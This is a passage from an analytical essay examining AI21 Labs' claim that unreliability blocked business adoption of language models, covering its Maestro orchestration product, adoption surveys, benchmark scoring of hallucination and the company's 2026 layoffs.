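Goshen used the same reasoning in his talk at the 2025 RAISE Summit. According to AI21's *AI all the work*, he said that language models are about 90% accurate on single tasks, which would mean that they get only about one in three ten-step tasks right.

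Real steps are not fully independent. A model that understands a company's accounts well will probably get several steps right together, so the true figure is higher than the one in the table. Some mistakes also do no harm, and later steps may correct others. Still, the calculation explains why a model could impress people in a demonstration and fail at a longer job.

If a checker catches a share c of the errors at each step, every correction works and the checker never rejects a good result, the chance of complete success is (p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ. With ten steps at 95% accuracy, a checker that catches 80% of errors raises that chance from 60% to 90%. Reaching the 95.2% break-even rate from the earlier example would require catching about 90% of errors.

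### "Prompt and pray"

Goshen criticized two common ways of building such systems. Developers could let a language model plan the task, which was flexible but unpredictable, or fix the sequence of steps in advance, which gave control but worked poorly for anything new. He proposed software that would plan each task as it came, with people overseeing it.

Shoham (2025) made a similar case in the Fortune article *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, published two days before Goshen's column. He used "prompt and pray" to mean giving a language model a request and hoping for a good answer. He attributed some of the low rate of production use to a natural learning curve, but most of it to the technology's shortcomings, which he listed as lack of access to recent or private data, faulty reasoning, high cost and lack of user control over all of these.

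Shoham considered the data problem "essentially solved" by retrieval-augmented generation, but the errors of the legal research tools suggest otherwise. He thought reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were still unpredictable and could be expensive, citing reports of OpenAI's o1 "thinking" for 30 minutes. He was writing about the models of early 2025, and reasoning models have become far more capable since.

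Shoham wrote in the article that companies never used language models on their own and already built them into larger systems, mostly by hand. If he is right, this complicates the argument about reliability, because the 6% figure would describe companies that already had checks and tools around their models. They may have lacked a cheaper way to build these systems, which would make development work part of the obstacle.

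### How Maestro works

AI21 launched Maestro on 10 March 2025. It worked with other companies' models as well as Jamba, and Globes thought it made AI21 look more like a seller of software services than a model maker. In 2026 AI21 narrowed its purpose to making agents more efficient. As launched, it handled a task roughly like this:

1. The user describes the task and separately lists up to ten requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on invented details. The user also sets a budget for computing.
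2. Maestro breaks the task into steps and works out several ways of completing it.
3. It estimates which approaches are most likely to succeed and tries as many as the budget allows, some of them in parallel.
4. It scores the result from 0 to 1 on each requirement and revises whatever falls short.
5. It stops when every requirement scores 1 or the budget runs out, then returns the result. The user can also get the scores and a record of the steps.

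AI21's *Walkthrough Guide* lists typical times of about 20 seconds for a low budget and 100 seconds for a high one on complex tasks. In one of its examples, a user asks for a smartphone review of 200 to 250 words with sections on pros and cons and a star rating. The review meets the length and section requirements but gives the rating as "4 out of 5", which scores 0.6, and then the budget runs out.

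That example fairly represents what Maestro offered. In its launch release, AI21 (2025) promised "guaranteed quality", but a user could receive a flawed result with a note on what was wrong. The note is useful because a company can send low-scoring results to an employee and let the others through. Goshen told theCUBE, a video programme run by SiliconANGLE's publisher, that a financial institution might produce hundreds of detailed reports a day this way and control both accuracy and cost.

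### The launch figures

AI21's main claim at the launch was that Maestro raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "by up to 50%" on complex tasks, and raised the accuracy of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini to above 95%. The figures came from AI21's internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025).

Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* reports that Maestro raised GPT-4o's score from about 85% to 91.9% on IFEval, a public test of whether a model follows instructions such as word limits. That is an improvement of about 8%, and a score of 85% cannot rise by 50%. But errors fell from about 15% to 8.1%, a drop of nearly half. AI21's 50% figure may refer to the reduction in errors, or it may come from a harder test on which the models scored lower without Maestro.

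IFEval also measures whether a model follows instructions, not whether its claims are true. A 200-word product description full of false claims would pass a check for that length. AI21 specified "instruction-following accuracy" in one sentence of the release but elsewhere wrote only "accuracy", which a buyer worried about hallucination could easily misread as factual accuracy.

The result on FRAMES is more relevant because its questions require a system to combine facts from several documents. Maestro got 75% right, compared with 69% for OpenAI's Assistants API and 59% for a system built with LlamaIndex, a retrieval toolkit. Maestro probably helped with factual questions, but one wrong answer in four is too many for work where mistakes are expensive.

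### What a checker cannot catch

Maestro scored a result only against the requirements the user listed. If the user did not ask for figures to match the source, a wrong figure could pass. Some requirements are also too vague to check, and AI21 advised users to avoid instructions such as "Make it good".

AI21's documentation describes a chat model that was asked to extract a date from a conversation and added the year 2023, although nobody had mentioned a year. With Maestro, the user can target this kind of hallucination directly by adding a requirement not to "invent, infer, or assume" details. A checker can enforce the requirement by comparing the output with the conversation, but since it has no other source, it cannot detect when a speaker gave the wrong date.

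The checker may also be a language model, with the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Vectara, which sells an alternative, warns of an "echo chamber" when one language model judges another. Goshen covered this problem in a talk on agents, according to Summify's *Reliability Is the Bottleneck for Agents*. Maestro could check requirements such as a word count with ordinary code, which is dependable. For requirements that need judgement, it used specialised models that each checked one requirement at a time. This improved the results, but the judgements could still be wrong.

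Trying many alternatives can make an imperfect checker less useful. Suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong, and the checker misses 20% of wrong answers. If Maestro makes five attempts instead of one, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer gets through rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Extra attempts do help on questions the model sometimes gets right.

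### Goshen's account of adoption

Goshen's statements about when businesses would start relying on AI changed between 2023 and 2025. In October 2023 he told SiliconANGLE that "more and more production deployments" would probably follow within six months. He gave no number, so the forecast is hard to judge. Eleven months later he told Calcalist's conference that only 6% of organisations had reached production.

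In an Amplify Partners interview published in May 2025, Goshen described 2023 as a year of "sporadic experimentation", 2024 as one of "massive experimentation" and 2025 as the year "when we're going to production". In 2023, though, he had said companies were already in a phase of "massive experimentation", about a year earlier than in his later account. Shoham was similarly hopeful in February 2025, when he predicted that "mass deployment" would come next.

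Goshen also changed what the 6% referred to. In the 2024 talk it was the share of organisations with generative AI in production. In his February 2025 column it was the share of companies that had "fully integrated" AI into their operations, a much stricter standard. That spring he told theCUBE that "only five, 6%" of generative AI projects reached production, which the programme's summary gives as less than 10%. A company that puts five of its 100 trials into production has a 5% success rate by project, but it still counts as an organisation with generative AI in production.

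The February column also contains evidence against a single main barrier, since the immediate obstacle for some companies was chip delivery. Goshen wrote that hardware shortages had made companies slower than expected to run AI on their own machines, and that some that ordered chips in early 2024 were only just receiving them.

In the Amplify interview, Goshen said a typical business might have tens of uses in production and thousands more waiting. Contrary Research quotes him explaining the backlog in almost the same words as in 2024: "The main reason is reliability." But companies with more ideas than people to carry them out would also have a long backlog, and Goshen himself had written in December 2024 that skilled staff were in short supply. Finding out which mattered more would require asking companies why particular projects had stalled.

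## Business adoption and AI21's retreat, 2025 to 2026

According to CTech, Goshen named only Amazon as the source of his 6% figure. It almost certainly comes from *CDO Agenda 2024* by Davenport, Bean and Wang, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sponsored. The survey in that report also included a question about companies' obstacles, but unreliability was not one of the answer options.

### The survey behind the 6%

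In summer 2023, Davenport and his co-authors asked 334 chief data officers and people in equivalent jobs how their companies were addressing generative AI. Nearly a third said employees were experimenting on their own, 21% allowed experiments within guidelines, 19% had departments trying out particular uses and 16% had banned generative AI. Only 6%, or about 20 people, reported an application in production.

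These answers were more than a year old when Goshen cited them in September 2024, and ChatGPT had been public for less than a year when the respondents gave them. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer to get from a trial to full use. Very few of them could have reached full use by summer 2023, even with a perfectly reliable model.

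When asked about the biggest challenge in realising the technology's potential, 46% of the data officers named data quality and 46% named finding the right uses. Guardrails for responsible use came next at 43%, then security and privacy at 42%. The other options covered skills, data literacy, employee behaviour and data infrastructure. No option mentioned hallucination or accuracy, so the survey neither supports nor refutes Goshen's ranking. Some respondents who worried about false answers may have chosen guardrails or data quality.

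Data officers may also name data as the problem because fixing it is their job. 71% agreed that they were focusing on other data projects that would deliver more tangible value, so many companies had not yet made generative AI a priority.

The sample does suit Goshen's argument in one respect. More than half of the respondents worked in finance, healthcare or government, according to AWS's *What's top of mind for Chief Data Officers going into 2024?*, and mistakes in those fields tend to have serious consequences. Jeff McMillan of Morgan Stanley told Davenport and colleagues that users should see which documents an answer came from and how confident the system was. AI21 was selling the first feature at the time and promised something like the second with Maestro.

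### Why projects stall

Challapally and colleagues came closer to asking why particular projects failed. They worked at MIT's Project NANDA, which develops technology for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They also asked executives and ordinary users to rate, from 1 to 10, how often they ran into common barriers. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concern about the quality of model output ranked second, ahead of poor user experience, weak executive support and difficulty managing change.

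This is decent evidence that unreliability was one barrier, and mild evidence that it was not the largest. But the ratings measure how often people encountered a barrier, and a rare problem can still end a project. The five leading barriers in the chart also do not include cost, security or data quality.

Challapally and colleagues nevertheless call it a myth that model quality, legal issues, data and risk are the main barriers to AI adoption. They blame tools that do not learn from feedback or fit into existing work. A lawyer told them she used ChatGPT for first drafts but not for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and "repeats the same mistakes". A tool that retained her corrections would also make fewer errors, so their explanation overlaps with Goshen's more than they acknowledge.

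Challapally and colleagues' headline figure is that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, but most of these had never piloted a task-specific tool. Of all organisations, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues counted a success only when users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, yet their summary describes the same 5% as having "reached production". They call the figures only "directionally accurate".

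General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with 40% of organisations using them. This counts against AI21's earlier argument that businesses needed narrow products. The lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool, but she still preferred ChatGPT for drafting. The gap between 40% and 5% is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers state the strict definition of success only for task-specific tools.

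Other surveys identified different leading obstacles. For AWS's *Generative AI Adoption Index* (2025), the consultancy Access Partnership surveyed 3,739 IT decision makers in nine countries. According to VentureBeat, organisations ran an average of 45 AI experiments in 2024, and shortages of skilled staff kept more than half from reaching production.

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents widely, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. Those concerns may well include inaccuracy, such as an agent acting on a false figure. When McKinsey asked which risks were highly relevant, 74% chose inaccuracy and 72% chose cybersecurity.

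The respondents' jobs probably explain some of the disagreement. Data officers named data, IT managers named staff, and McKinsey's respondents, who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, named security and risk. The surveys cannot be combined into a single ranking because they offered different options to different kinds of respondents. Inaccuracy ranked high wherever people could choose it, but it was not clearly the top reason for not using AI in any of the surveys.

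Other executives have also cited reliability as a barrier. Goldman's *Industry leaders say companies are adopting AI, but cost and reliability remain* (2024) reports that leaders from Adobe, Wayfair and other companies named cost and reliability as key challenges at a lunch discussion in July 2024. In 2026 Bryan Silverthorn, a research director at Amazon, blamed poor reliability for the small number of agents in production. Enterprise DNA's *Amazon* (2026), a second-hand account of his talk, gives the share as 5% of agents in its headline but 5% of companies just below it. Goshen had similarly applied his 6% figure to both organisations and projects.

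### How far business use has grown

Whatever the main barrier to business use was, it did not stop 60% of organisations investing in AI from implementing generative AI by late 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production also rose, from 17% to 42%, which S&P Global attributed to the faster uptake. Companies that try more projects will abandon more of them, so a high failure rate can accompany rapid growth in the number of companies using the technology.

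The most recent large survey is *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), for which McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. It found that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, about the same as a year earlier. Of those organisations, 44% were extending it across the company, up from 38%. These figures cover all kinds of AI and rely on employees' accounts of their own companies, so they are not directly comparable with the 6% from 2023.

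McKinsey did not ask its survey respondents to rank barriers, but one in five said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. Only 37% credited AI with any effect on company profits, the same share as a year earlier. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, wrote that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". This is her judgement, not a survey result, and McKinsey sells advice on this problem.

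Spending has grown faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. Some of that came from consumers, and some from existing customers using the models more heavily. Still, growth this large makes it unlikely that unreliability was keeping businesses in general away from language models in 2026.

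### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because of how developers score them. They also argue that some errors follow from the initial training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will probably get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model work them out.

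Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training a model to top these benchmarks teaches it to guess.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

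| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model is slightly better by the usual measure, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The questions are deliberately hard and come without documents, so neither error rate applies to ordinary office work.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A business can calculate its break-even point the same way. If a right answer gains it $5 and a wrong one loses it $100, t is about 95.2% and the penalty is 20 points. A benchmark that subtracts nothing for wrong answers is therefore a poor guide for such a business.

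The explanation supports both Goshen's view that hallucination is a basic fault of the models and the kind of refusal AI21 built into Contextual Answers in 2023. It is less helpful to AI21's business, because if scoring causes much of the problem, the makers of general models can change how they train and score them. Customers would then have less reason to buy a separate product for its ability to decline questions.

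### Fewer errors, or errors that are easier to catch

Business use may have grown because models made fewer mistakes. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and use has risen over the same period, but prices per token also fell and employees gained experience. None of the surveys measured how often models were wrong in the work companies gave them, so the link between falling errors and growing use is inferred from timing.

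Businesses may have adopted language models first for work where mistakes are quick to catch. A programmer can run code and its tests in minutes, while checking a legal memo means reading the sources. In 2023, the data officers surveyed for *CDO Agenda 2024* put customer service first among the uses they were prioritising, at 44%, and code generation third, at 36%. AWS's *2025 CDO insights* reports that software engineering led adoption, at 61%, in a later study of 646 organisations described in AWS's *Data and Generative AI*. The two studies had different respondents and questions, but companies seem to have prioritised customer service in their plans and made the most progress with software.

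Ease of checking is not the only possible reason programmers have adopted language models. Programmers are also comfortable with new tools, there is a huge amount of public code to train on, and coding assistants fit easily into the software programmers already use. The theory also has to account for McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which about 47% of respondents said their companies were using chatbots on a large scale, compared with about 20% for coding agents. This could still fit the theory, since a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. But if the theory is compatible with both results, neither is strong evidence for it.

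The same survey found that companies most often used agents at scale in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Knowledge management can include answering employees' questions from company documents, which is what AI21 sold Contextual Answers to do. Those answers are harder to check than code, though a link to the source helps.

Companies were also willing to use AI despite some errors. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, 51% of respondents reported at least one bad consequence from AI, and inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%.

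Both explanations are probably partly right. As models improve, more jobs become worth giving them, starting with those whose results are easy to check. If so, Goshen's argument holds best for work where errors are expensive and hard to spot, and is much weaker for business use as a whole.

### AI21 stops selling models

AI21 did not share in this growth. On 18 May 2026 it announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling its language models, according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. The company said the models remained a foundation of its expertise but did not bring in enough money on their own. Maestro became its only product. Globes wrote that AI21 had struggled to sell Jamba but had done relatively well with Maestro.

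AI21 also gave Maestro a narrower purpose. At its launch in 2025, the company had promoted it mainly as a way to make results more accurate. Now it said the problem was to balance quality, cost and speed while keeping an agent reliable. An agent's developer has to choose models, tools, a way of carrying out the task and methods of control, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* describes how Maestro is meant to choose:

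1. It learns to predict what each combination will cost and how likely it is to succeed.
2. It runs simulations to compare the combinations.
3. It selects the one that gives the best results for the money.

The best choice depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose one combination costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, and another costs $1 and succeeds 98% of the time. If a success earns $5 and a failure costs $100, the cheap one loses an average of $5.60 per task and the expensive one earns $1.90. If a failure costs only $1, the cheap one is better, earning $4.30 per task compared with $3.88 for the expensive one.

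All of this depends on accurate predictions. If the expensive combination succeeds 95% of the time instead of the predicted 98%, the company in the first case loses $1.25 per task while believing it is making money. Press reports of AI21's announcement included no figures on how accurate the predictions were.

The company still made the reliability argument, but more modestly. Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff after sale talks* describes running reliable, accurate and efficient agents as "one of the main barriers" to wide adoption, whereas in 2024 Goshen had called unreliability the main reason.

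Nebius, a cloud computing company and AI21's largest named customer, had similar concerns. It had discussed buying AI21 but signed a commercial agreement instead. According to Dong's *AI Agent时代的云基础设施是怎样的* (2026), Nebius co-founder Roman Chernin said at a 2026 conference that small errors add up as an agent works, and that one bad plan could use ten times the intended budget. In 2025, Goshen had made the same point about errors adding up.

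AI21 said it had signed contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with several customers, including Nebius, to use Maestro. Sources cited in Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* said Nebius was instead paying tens of millions for AI21's engineering team, many of whom would move to Nebius's offices. AI21 denied that it had been sold. If the sources are right, the contract is weaker evidence of demand for Maestro than AI21's announcement suggests.

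Reports also conflict on how much money AI21 had raised. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* puts the total at about $336 million, with the last major round in 2023. On 7 July 2026, Orbach (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, gave $636 million, including a later $300 million round that Calcalist says "never materialized". Orbach also links that round to the $1.4 billion valuation from 2023. Most likely, the round was planned and reported but never completed, and the higher total includes it by mistake.

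### What AI21's failure says about the claim

Calcalist offers several explanations for AI21's decline. The company divided its effort between business models and consumer products such as Wordtune, and it maintained an expensive operation while expecting a breakthrough that did not come. It had a small home market and far richer competitors. Shashua co-founded another AI company in late 2023 and withdrew from AI21's daily business. Critics also thought AI21 reflected his habit of trying to educate a market instead of adapting to it, although Calcalist acknowledges that the bet on reliability "may have had merit".

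Calcalist cites industry estimates that AI21's annual revenue stayed below $50 million for several years. It gives about $400 million for the French company Mistral and $200 million for Canada's Cohere. Those two figures are annualised rates, which project a recent period over a full year and so exceed what a growing company earned over the past year, but the gap is still large. Cohere also concentrated on business customers, so it is unlikely that AI21 failed simply because businesses would not buy language models from a smaller supplier.

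These events are weak evidence about whether hallucination was the main barrier. Goshen could have been right about the problem even if AI21's product solved it no better than its rivals' products did. He could also have been right in 2023 and later overtaken by improvements in general models. Success would have been weak evidence too, since customers might have bought AI21's models for their price or handling of long documents.

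If unreliability was the main barrier for businesses, and AI21's models were clearly more reliable than the alternatives, many companies should have been willing to pay for them. They were not, so at least one of those claims is doubtful, unless poor management or lack of money kept AI21 from reaching buyers. The claim about AI21's models is easier to give up, because published tests had never shown that Jamba hallucinated less than its competitors.

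Shashua's plan to leave the company and its board became public in July 2026. That November, Goshen and Shoham gave a joint interview to Globes, *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (Gilad, 2026). The headline quotes one of the founders as saying, "We went through five stages of grief in an hour." Gilad counts four changes in AI21's business focus and describes the interview as covering a healthy parting from Shashua, the founders' mistakes and a new product that Nvidia has embraced.
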